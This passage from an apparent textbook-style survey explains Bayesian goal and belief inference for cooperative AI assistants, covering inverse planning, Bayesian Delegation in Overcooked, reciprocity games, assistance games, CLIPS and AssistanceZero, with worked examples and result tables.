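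In the kitchen where one soup is ready and another pot needs an onion, the plates are on the left and the onions are on the right. A step to the left is worth 2 to someone who wants to serve the soup and 1 to someone who wants an onion. These values are swapped for a step to the right. Before the person moves, the two goals are equally likely. With $\beta=1$, someone who wants to serve steps left with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)\approx 0.73$, and someone who wants an onion does so with probability 0.27. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants to serve by $0.73/0.27\approx e^{\beta}\approx 2.7$.

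| Steps to the left | Belief in serving, β = 1 | Belief in serving, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

An observer who assumes $\beta=0.1$ expects nearly random behaviour, and needs 30 steps to become as confident as the other observer is after three. A step to the right cancels one to the left, so a single slip doesn't ruin the inference. The inference also depends on the prior. If this person serves the soup only one time in ten, three steps to the left with $\beta=1$ raise the probability that they intend to serve it from 0.10 to 0.69.

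The observer can also predict what comes next, by averaging the predictions for each goal according to how likely the goal is:

$$P(a_{T+1}\mid a_{1:T},s_{1:T+1})=\sum_{g}P(a_{T+1}\mid s_{T+1},g)\,P(g\mid a_{1:T},s_{1:T})$$

After two steps to the left, the probability of a third is $0.73\times0.88+0.27\times0.12$, or about 0.68.

### How well this matches people's judgements

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed them animations of a dot, presented as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze. In the first experiment, each alien was heading for one of three places marked A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and 16 people rated how likely each destination was. The researchers varied the path, the position of C and the shape of a wall to make 99 animations.

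The wall shows why an agent's alternatives matter. If the wall is solid, an alien has to go round it to reach either A or B, so going round is weak evidence of which one it wants. If the wall has a gap, the shortest way to B is through it. Participants who saw an alien go round a wall with a gap rated B clearly less likely to be its goal, as the formula predicts.

The researchers compared versions of inverse planning that allowed different kinds of goal. In one, the alien had a single fixed destination. In another, it could change destination along the way, and in a third, it could make a hidden stop on the way. They also tested the simple heuristic that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved toward. In the second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an alien take up to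 four paths and predicted which of two routes it would choose from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Judging the goal during the path | Judging an earlier goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
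| Intermediate stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic came close to people's ratings in the first two experiments because an alien is usually heading for whatever it last moved toward. It failed when the alien's latest step was consistent with two destinations and only its earlier path distinguished them. After an alien had gone around a wall with a gap in it, people still rated destination A nearly twice as likely as destination B, while the heuristic's ratings for the two were about equal.

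In the third experiment, an alien that kept passing through the same out-of-the-way spot from different starting points probably meant to go there. The intermediate-stop model reached this conclusion at about the same rate as people did. Such a model could explain any wobble in a path by adding a stop, but Bayes' rule limits this because the prior makes goals with extra stops less likely. The changing-goal model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes.

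No version did best in all three experiments, and the best value of $\beta$ ranged from 0.5 in the second to 5 in the third. The researchers fitted these values to people's answers, but tested the models on judgements held back from the fitting. The results therefore support the form of the reasoning more strongly than any particular list of goals. An agent helping a stranger needs a suitable list of goals and value of $\beta$ beforehand.

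### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

The maze models assume that the alien knows everything about its surroundings, but people often act on false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends inverse planning to cover such beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A building hides a second parking spot, which might hold a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or nothing. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although no Mexican truck appeared.

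The model reaches the same conclusion by considering what the student wants, what he believes and what he can see, all at once. For a single action it computes

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,o,s\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid b_1,d)\,P(b_1\mid o,b_0)\,P(o\mid s)\,P(b_0,d,s)$$

The last factor is the prior over his initial belief $b_0$, his desires $d$ and the actual situation $s$. $P(o\mid s)$ is the probability that he would see $o$ from where he stands, and $P(b_1\mid o,b_0)$ is the probability that seeing it would change his belief from $b_0$ to $b_1$. The first factor is the same rule with $\beta$, except that his plan now depends on what he believes, not on what is true. Every step takes some effort, so walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he hopes for something better behind the building. If he turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, then Lebanese food was not what he hoped for.

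Sixteen people judged desires and beliefs in 73 such scenes. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only a person's path and had to work out where three hidden food carts were. They knew which carts the person preferred and that the person's two favorites might be closed. The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions, one in which the person always knows the truth and one in which walking takes no effort. They also tested a formula that predicts the ratings directly from the person's movements, without representing mental states.

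| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Person always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement formula | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The hidden carts provide the best evidence for the full model, because the movement formula did much worse there even with 48 weights fitted to people's answers. In the first experiment, the formula predicted beliefs as well as the full model did. The high correlation for desires comes from 73 scenes of only seven types, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes no longer tracked people's judgements of desire. They had also left out five scenes in which the person's behaviour didn't fit any rational explanation.

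Baker and colleagues claim that people reach the conclusions the formula gives, not that they consider every combination of belief and desire. They suggest that a deep neural network could learn to make the same inferences quickly and approximately. If so, good evidence for Bayesian theory of mind in people does not show that an artificial agent needs an explicit model of mental states.

### When people plan badly

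The rule with $\beta$ treats mistakes as random slips, but people also make mistakes because they don't plan far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) modeled this limited planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their simulated person searches for a plan only up to a random limit, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each of which combines a goal with a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that fit the person's latest action. To save computation, it extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it.

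In one maze, a player collects keys to open doors and reach one of three gems. The player takes one key, moves on, and then goes back for a second key that only the blue gem requires. When the player turned back, the new method's inference switched to the blue gem, much as human observers' did. A standard Bayesian method with random slips still gave the yellow gem a high probability, because it models undoing a step as a fairly likely slip. Over ten paths, the new method's inferences correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard method, though only eight people took part.

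The researchers also used the method on paths from five real players, who may not have planned in the way the method assumes. Three quarters of the way through a path, the method ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the problems in a second task, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In both tasks, the method had a complete list of the possible goals.

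### Bayesian Delegation

Unlike an observer, a partner has to act as well as guess what the other person is doing, and its actions change what that person should do next. Wang and colleagues handle this with a method called Bayesian Delegation. In their simulated kitchens, cooks chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. The program breaks each recipe into *sub-tasks*, such as bringing a tomato to a knife, and identifies which ones the cooks can start at any moment.

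A *task allocation* assigns every cook to a sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four allocations, two in which the cooks split up and two in which they work on the same thing. Each agent keeps a probability for every allocation. The prior comes from the state of the kitchen:

$$P(z)\;\propto\;\sum_{\mathcal T\in z}\frac{1}{V_{\mathcal T}(s)}$$

Here $z$ is an allocation, and $V_{\mathcal T}(s)$ is the estimated cost of finishing sub-task $\mathcal T$ from the present situation. A sub-task that would cost 5 steps contributes 0.2 and one that would cost 20 contributes 0.05, so the agent expects cooks to do what they can finish soon. Allocations with a sub-task that nobody can start yet get zero. After every step, the agent multiplies the probability of each allocation by the likelihood of what all the cooks just did:

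$$P(z\mid \text{history})\;\propto\;P(z)\prod_{t}\prod_{i}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_{z_i}(s_t,a_{i,t})\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the sub-task of cook $i$. (The program also divides each likelihood by its sum over the possible actions, as before.) It returns to the prior whenever a sub-task is finished or a new one becomes possible.

The agent includes itself among the cooks it watches and ignores what it privately intended a moment ago. Two agents who have watched the same game will therefore hold nearly the same beliefs about who is doing what, so they can settle on the same division of labour without speaking. The hunting model in *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* extends this idea by having each hunter infer the intention of an imaginary single agent, "We", that controls all the hunters.

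To choose an action, the agent takes the most probable allocation and finds its own sub-task in it. If the other cook has a different sub-task, the agent predicts that cook's movements and plans around them. If the two share a sub-task, the agent plans as if a central planner directed both cooks, then carries out its own half of the best joint plan. Joint planning lets the agents discover that they can pass food over a counter that neither can cross.

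Wang and colleagues tested the method with three recipes in three kitchens, and stopped each game after 100 steps. They compared the method with four simpler agents. One starts with equal probabilities and updates them. Another uses the informed prior but never updates it from the other cooks' behaviour. A third never considers sharing a sub-task, and the fourth, a greedy agent, does whatever it can finish fastest. In the first test, all the cooks in a team were of the same type.

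| Agent | Steps, two cooks | Sub-tasks done, two cooks | Steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks done, three cooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 34.5 | 96% |
| Equal priors | 50.4 | 94% | 56.8 | 91% |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 95% | 41.3 | 92% |
| No shared sub-tasks | 71.6 | 61% | 67.2 | 67% |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 57% | 75.9 | 62% |

With two cooks, the agents with fixed beliefs needed 2.3 more steps than Bayesian Delegation, a difference that could be chance given standard errors of 1.6 and 1.4 steps. Removing the informed prior added 15 steps. Most of the gain in two-cook teams therefore came from a good guess about what a sensible cook would do in that kitchen, and little from watching the partner. All the cooks in a team also computed their prior in the same way, which would help them agree even if they never watched each other.

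Updating beliefs mattered more with three cooks, where agents with fixed beliefs took nearly seven extra steps. It also helped when the recipe's tasks could be done in several orders and a counter split the kitchen in two. Agents that updated their beliefs could give way to each other there, while agents with fixed beliefs sometimes got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, because neither would put its object down for the other to pick up.

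The mixed teams came closer to the problem of meeting a stranger. Each agent played with the four other types, and the average number of steps was 48.3 for Bayesian Delegation, 48.8 for equal priors and 50.0 for fixed beliefs, with standard errors of about 0.8. The agent that never shares a sub-task averaged 62.5 and the greedy agent 63.4. Agents that could consider working together took far fewer steps than those that could not, but among them, inference from the partner's behaviour brought at most a small advantage. All the partners were also planners that used the same list of sub-tasks, so they varied much less than a group of people would.

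The researchers then asked 45 people to watch two agents in six scenes and judge what each one was doing. In one scene, a cook moved to put a chopped tomato on a counter, perhaps to plate it or to free its hands for the lettuce. Within a few steps, both the people and the model rated plating as more likely. Over 51 such judgements, Bayesian Delegation matched people's average judgements better than the four simpler agents did. Wang and colleagues say the model was never trained on human data, but they set $\beta$ to 1.3 because this value fitted these judgements best. One fitted number can't account for the whole match, but it means the comparison wasn't entirely independent of the human judgements.

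Bayesian Delegation has a weakness in long joint tasks. For example, one cook may have to pass a lettuce and a tomato across the counter. After passing the lettuce, it cannot tell that its part in chopping the lettuce is over, so it keeps attending to that sub-task instead of fetching the tomato.

### Inferring whether a partner will cooperate

Cooks who share a reward never have to wonder whether their partner is on their side. In many other situations, a partner may take help and give nothing back. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that infers whether others reciprocate. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. It chooses the action with the highest value of

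$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\,B_{ij}$$

where $R_i$ is its own payoff, $R_j$ is the payoff of player $j$, and $B_{ij}$ is its belief that $j$ is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. If it is certain that the other player is of the same type, it values that player's payoff as much as its own. If it is certain of the opposite, it acts selfishly.

In the simplest game, a player can give up 1 so that the other player gains 3, or keep everything. Giving is worth $-1+3B$ to a Bayesian Reciprocator, so it gives whenever its belief $B$ is above one third. Its prior is 0.5, so it starts by giving, and it then updates $B$ by Bayes' rule. The likelihood uses an error rate $\varepsilon$ instead of $\beta$. Under this model, players do what is best by their own values with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise act at random.

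Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and Alice might be one too, or might be selfish or unconditionally altruistic. With $\varepsilon=0.025$, the formulas give Bob these beliefs about her:

| What has happened | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice keeps on the first move | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Bob keeps, then Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
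| Both give twice, then Alice keeps | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Alice keeps in each of the last three rows. Her choice looks selfish when she has no reason to keep, like fair retaliation when Bob has just kept, and like an accident after two gifts. A rule based only on the last move could not distinguish these cases.

To interpret Alice's retaliation, Bob has to know what Alice thinks of him. That depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on without end. The program avoids this regress by assuming that both players know they have seen the same events. Bob then assumes Alice believes whatever an outsider would conclude from those events. Bayesian Delegation uses much the same method.

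The researchers wanted the agent to work in more than one game, so they wrote a program that generates a new one for every encounter. It varies the number of players, the choices available, and the costs and benefits of helping. They then simulated evolution in a population of ten players. At each step, a randomly chosen player copies another, usually a successful one, or occasionally switches to a random type.

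Against selfish and altruistic players, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once pairs met for at least three rounds. With nine rounds, it stayed ahead until about 30% of actions were errors. It also outcompeted players that try to keep payoffs equal. When players met only once but could often watch others play, it still spread, because it can learn from other players' games in the same way as from its own. This worked less well if players sometimes misperceived what had happened, because each wrongly assumed that the others had seen the same thing. Selfish players took over once 7.5% of observations were wrong.

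Well-known simple strategies cannot play these invented games, because they work only if it is specified in advance which action counts as cooperating. To compare against them, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The strategies included tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and a more generous version that often cooperates after a defection. Others were "win-stay, lose-shift", which changes its move after a bad result, and Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then cooperates again. There were also strategies that extort the partner, always cooperate or always defect.

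Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, cooperation survived only when errors were rare, games were long and helping brought large benefits. In those conditions, win-stay, lose-shift did best if players moved at the same time, and Forgiver did best if they took turns. Constant defection won under most other conditions. When the Bayesian Reciprocator was included, it became the most common strategy in nearly all the conditions tested, with the same settings for both versions of the game. The simple cooperative strategies broke down completely once more than 10% of moves were errors, but the Bayesian Reciprocator remained the most common strategy at two to three times that rate.

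This is good evidence that inferring a partner's motives works better than following a fixed rule. It is weaker evidence that inference works with unfamiliar types of partner, because the Bayesian Reciprocator's prior covered every type of player in the simulation. None of its rivals was a network trained with varied partners, which might also have learned to tell retaliation from selfishness.

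## From inferred goals and beliefs to useful help

In most Overcooked experiments, all the cooks want to deliver soup, so they only have to work out who is doing what. When a person wants help from a household robot, usually only the person knows what the help is for. The robot must choose between actions whose value depends on a goal it can only infer.

### The assistance game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) treats the person as a fixed part of the environment with a hidden goal. The assistant sees the situation and everything the person does, and it can choose to do nothing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player, who can choose actions partly to teach the assistant. This is an *assistance game*, a cooperative game in which the person knows the goal and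 the assistant must infer it while helping.

The game begins with a random draw of a situation $s_0$ and a goal $\theta$ from a prior that both players know. The person sees both, but the assistant sees only the situation. At each step the person takes an action $a^H$, the assistant takes an action $a^R$, and both receive the same reward. They try to maximise

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

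where $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The person's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ can depend only on what it has observed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies uses nothing except the current situation and the assistant's posterior over $\theta$.

The reward depends on the real goal and not on the assistant's guess, so a confident mistake is costly. Suppose a robot can fetch a plate or an onion for someone in the kitchen. The right item is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Watching the person take one more step costs 0.1, and asking a question that settles the matter costs 0.3. Clearing the counter is worth 0.3 whichever item the person wants. If each step is as informative as in the earlier kitchen example with $\beta=1$, the options have these expected values:

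| Belief that the person wants the plate | Fetch the plate now | Watch one step, then fetch | Ask, then fetch | Clear the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

At a belief of 0.50, the robot should ask. If it cannot speak, it should wait and watch, unless the penalty for watching is above 0.16, in which case it should clear the counter, which helps under either goal. At 0.95, it should fetch the plate. Even if the person stepped toward the onions, its belief would only fall to 0.87, so watching could not change its decision.

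The person's best action also changes when an assistant is learning from it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If $\theta=0.52$, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumes people act as if alone would infer a clear preference from two paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, which loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

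A robot that misses this kind of signal can be impossible to steer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with a block-building task. The person wants one of two shapes, and two stacked blocks are already in place. For the first shape, the next block has to go at the side. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A perfectly rational person working alone would therefore put the next block at the side every time for the first shape and half the time for the second. If the robot's prior for the first shape is $b$, a block at the side raises it to $2b/(1+b)$. When $b$ is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the second shape, even if the person wants the first. Putting a block on top would not help the person either, and assuming a higher $\beta$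 does not remove the limit.

To solve this, the robot can assume that the person anticipates how it will interpret their action. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to put the block on top, which rules out the first shape. A block at the side therefore suggests that the person wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning reaches an optimal solution in a certain class of games, which includes only games where a single action can distinguish the goals.

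In general, assistance games are very hard to solve. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, so no fast general method is known. They also show that when the person is competent alone and help never does harm, a rule that looks one step ahead loses, on average, no more than the entropy of the goal distribution compared with an assistant that knows the goal. With eight equally likely goals, that is an average of at most three missed chances to help. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning methods for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly. Most practical systems simplify the problem by fixing a model of the person and finding a good response to it.

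### Combining words with movements

People often give instructions that make sense only to someone who can see what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant for such instructions, called CLIPS. Its model of the person is a planner who works out what both partners should do, starts on her own part, and may mention a few of the planned steps aloud. A language model estimates how likely her words would be as a way of expressing those steps. CLIPS then treats words and movements as joint evidence:

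$$P(g,\pi\mid\text{evidence})\;\propto\;P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(u_t\mid s_t,\pi)\,P(a^H_t\mid s_t,\pi)$$

Here $g$ is her goal, $\pi$ is the joint plan, and $u_t$ is what she says at step $t$, if anything.

Suppose she wants one of three gems, yellow, blue or green, and asks for a red key. The probability that she would make this request is 0.6 if she wants yellow or blue, and zero if she wants green, which needs no red key. The probability that she would take the path she took is 0.2 if she wants yellow and 0.7 if she wants blue or green. Her words alone leave yellow and blue tied, and her path alone leaves blue and green tied. Multiplying the two probabilities for each gem and normalizing the results gives blue a probability of 0.78.

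CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence, whereas an agent using Bayesian Delegation counts its own actions as well as the other cooks'. If an assistant treated its own inactivity as part of the joint plan, it might conclude that the person has a goal for which she needs no help.

For each available action, CLIPS estimates how much effort reaching each possible goal would still take afterward. It averages these estimates, weighting each goal by its posterior probability, and takes the action with the lowest average. In one maze, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but two doors are red. Only one leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so CLIPS unlocks that one without determining which gem she wants. In another maze, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

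The researchers wrote 30 problems in this game, where the goal is one of four gems behind locked doors, and 25 in a simulated household. In one household problem, the person puts out three plates and asks for forks and knives, and the assistant must infer that she wants three of each. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only words or only movements, and with a literal assistant that interpreted the instruction without considering the person's goal. They also tested GPT-4V, an early language model that could take images as input. For the gem game, 100 people chose the likely goals and the best way to help. In the table, precision is the share of an assistant's chosen forms of help that were right, and plan length is relative to CLIPS.

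| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Plan length | Correlation with people's choices of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| Movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.45 |
| Literal, most efficient reading | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.11 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – |

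In the household, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from movements alone. These results support using both kinds of evidence. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had already found, in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, that instructions help both people and a similar model identify a team's goal sooner. But the CLIPS problems often depended on context, which put the literal assistant at a disadvantage, and GPT-4V is too old to indicate how current models would perform. CLIPS also worked with a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan it expected. The 100 participants judged what would help but received no help themselves.

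CLIPS also becomes impractical when there are many possible goals, because it considers every goal on its list. It cannot ask questions, and its way of averaging costs leaves out the value of the information an action would provide.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, address both limits for assistants built on language models. Their method, REVOIR, has the language model propose a handful of possible intentions and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. For each candidate question, it simulates the user's answers, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if

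$$V^{\text{ask}}>V^{\text{act}}$$

where $V^{\text{ask}}$ is the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the cost of asking and answering, and $V^{\text{act}}$ is the value of acting now. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, acting also brings information, and $V^{\text{act}}$ includes it.

In a test with cooking tasks, simulated users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering test, users could correct wrong answers, and REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method. Language models that relied on general reasoning asked fewer questions and became less accurate as their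 reasoning effort increased. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and no real users have tested it yet.

### When the person is mistaken

CLIPS plans for the person from the actual state of the maze, as if she knew it too, which can lead to mistakes if she doesn't. Suppose she keeps a key in a drawer that also holds scissors. While she is out, a housemate moves the key to a shelf, and only the robot sees it. When she comes home and walks to the drawer, a robot that assumes she knows where everything is will conclude that she wants the scissors. But she would be just as likely to walk there if she wanted the key and believed it was still in the drawer. A robot that considers both her goal and her belief can tell her that the key has moved, or wait to see whether she takes the scissors.

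Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) tested a model of this kind of inference, LaBToM, in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*. A player in the gem game looks for keys hidden in boxes and may be wrong about where they are. The model represents the player's belief as a set of weighted possible worlds. With one key and three boxes, it considers every way to spread three equal tokens over the boxes, which gives ten possible beliefs, from certainty about one box to equal confidence in all three. When the player opens an empty box, the model removes the worlds in which that box held the key. Like the model of the student and the food trucks, it then infers the goal, the starting belief and the actual situation together.

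To compare this with what people say about beliefs, the program translates English sentences into statements about probability. "Might" requires a probability of at least 0.20, "believes" at least 0.75 and "must" at least 0.95. If two tokens are on box 1 and one is on box 2, the player thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1 but might be in box 2, and does not believe outright that it is in box 1.

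In the experiment, 42 people watched animations and wrote sentences about the player's beliefs. Another 198 rated how likely a selection of these sentences was to be true, with half judging the player's current beliefs and half the player's initial beliefs. In one scene, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and turns back toward box 3. Ratings from both people and the model then fell for the claim that the player believed box 3 was empty. They fell less for the claim that the player had believed this from the start, since the player might have just thought box 2 was the better choice.

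| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| Player heads straight for the goal without planning | 0.40 |
| Player always knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 |

The version in which the player always knows the truth failed almost completely, and this is the important comparison. Ying and colleagues chose the thresholds and $\beta$ to fit these ratings, but they report that the full model kept its advantage even with deliberately unfavourable settings. The two language models date from 2024. LaBToM only observes, so the study shows that it interprets mistaken people much as other people do, but does not measure whether this leads to better help.

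### Planning agents with human partners

Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, had people play with agents that infer intentions. In their version of Overcooked, players pick, chop and cook vegetables and serve the soup. The paper describes two kinds of agent, both of which plan well and need no training. The simpler one chooses a sub-task by its value and distance, and ignores what its partner is doing. The other uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's sub-task from the partner's last move, starting from equal probabilities. If both would choose the same sub-task and the partner is closer, the agent chooses a different one.

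Of the study's 111 participants, 27 played with the simpler agent, 28 with the agent that had theory of mind, and 56 with each other in pairs, all on five maps. Human pairs scored highest. Teams with the theory-of-mind agent scored 121.8 points more than teams with the simpler agent (95% confidence interval 69.7 to 173.9). A soup earns 150 points if it is served the moment someone orders it, minus one point for each step of delay.

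The benefit was largest on maps where the sub-tasks were far apart, so two players chasing the same onion wasted many steps. The researchers expected a similar benefit on the two maps where each player was better placed for different jobs, but they did not find it. In simulations, adding an agent with theory of mind helped a team more when the team already had others like it.

This is direct evidence that an explicit partner model can help real people, which the tests of Bayesian Delegation with simulated cooks could not provide. But Lim and colleagues compared their agent with one that ignored its partner. An agent that left each job to whoever was closest to it, without inferring anything, might have gained some of the same benefit. They also did not test a network trained with simulated partners. They regard the two approaches as complementary, because their agents could play without practice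 but could not discover new strategies, such as passing ingredients across a counter.

### AssistanceZero

Lim and colleagues' agents choose from a short list of sub-tasks, and CLIPS from a short list of goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with too many possible goals to list. A person builds a house in the block-building game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The space has 1,100 positions and ten types of block (including air), which allows more than $10^{400}$ goals. Each block placed or removed correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

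The assistant, also called AssistanceZero, uses a neural network with a memory of the game so far. From this history $h$, the network predicts which type of block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions and estimates how well the game will go. A search program then simulates possible sequences of moves, drawing the person's actions from the network's predictions. It scores each move by averaging over the predicted goals:

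$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta}R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

where $h'$ is the history after the move. During training, the assistant practises with a simulated person on many different houses. The network learns to predict the true blueprints and the person's actions, and to suggest the moves that the search favours.

AssistanceZero has an explicit distribution over people's possible goals but no stated rule for how those goals produce actions. It learns that connection from practice, so it falls between modeling people's mental states explicitly and training with diverse simulated partners.

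Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard *model-free* method, which adjusts a policy by trial and error without predicting the goal or planning ahead. Both methods trained with the same simulated person, a network that imitated human players, and then helped it build new houses.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
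| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The researchers think PPO failed because the reward was too noisy for it to learn both to infer the goal and to act on it at the same time. Early in training, most blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Once trained, AssistanceZero performed just as well without search, using only its network's output, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

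The result suggests that implicit partner modelling can fail, since a network with memory and thousands of varied goals to practise on did not learn to help. But AssistanceZero was also trained to predict the true blueprints, which gave it much richer feedback than reward alone. The best version of PPO received a less informative addition, an extra training signal for placing correct blocks. The comparison therefore favours separating prediction from action, but it does not show how well a model-free network would do with richer feedback.

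The choice of simulated person also affected how well the assistants performed. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated people, some of them based on recordings of five real people. After five minutes alone, real people had completed 42% of a house, compared with 97% for a simulated person trained purely to earn reward, 17% for one that only imitated the recordings, and 44% for one that combined imitation with search. Assistants trained with this last kind did best across the set of simulated people, and those trained with the kind trained purely to earn reward did worst. This suggests that a nearly perfectly rational simulated partner is a poor substitute for a person, at least in this task.

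Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert and with a network trained to imitate an expert assistant, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation network and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The study did not include PPO or a planner with a stated list of goals. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed several others.

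## When training on a population amounts to Bayesian inference

In theory, the PPO assistant in the house-building study should have learned to infer what the person wanted. It had a memory and practised on many hidden blueprints, and the policy that earns the most reward under those conditions acts as if it applied Bayes' rule. The same is true of an agent that practises with a population of partners. However, this argument is about the best possible policy, which training may not find.

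### From a population to a posterior

Suppose the training program draws partner $k$ with probability $p_k$ and doesn't tell the agent which one it drew. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen in the episode before it acts at step $t$. The probability of this history depends on the draw, the kitchen, the agent's own actions and the partner's actions $a^H$. Only the draw and the partner's actions depend on who the partner is, so the rest cancels when Bayes' rule compares the partners:

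$$P(k\mid h_t)\;\propto\;p_k\prod_{u<t}\pi_k(a^H_u\mid h_u)$$

Among all the training episodes that begin with $h_t$, this is the share in which the partner is $k$. In those episodes, the partner's next action follows the probabilities

$$P(a^H_t\mid h_t)=\sum_k P(k\mid h_t)\,\pi_k(a^H_t\mid h_t)$$

An inverse planner predicts the next action with the same formula, except that it sums over goals instead of partners. Working backwards from the end of the episode, the highest expected reward from $h_t$ onward is

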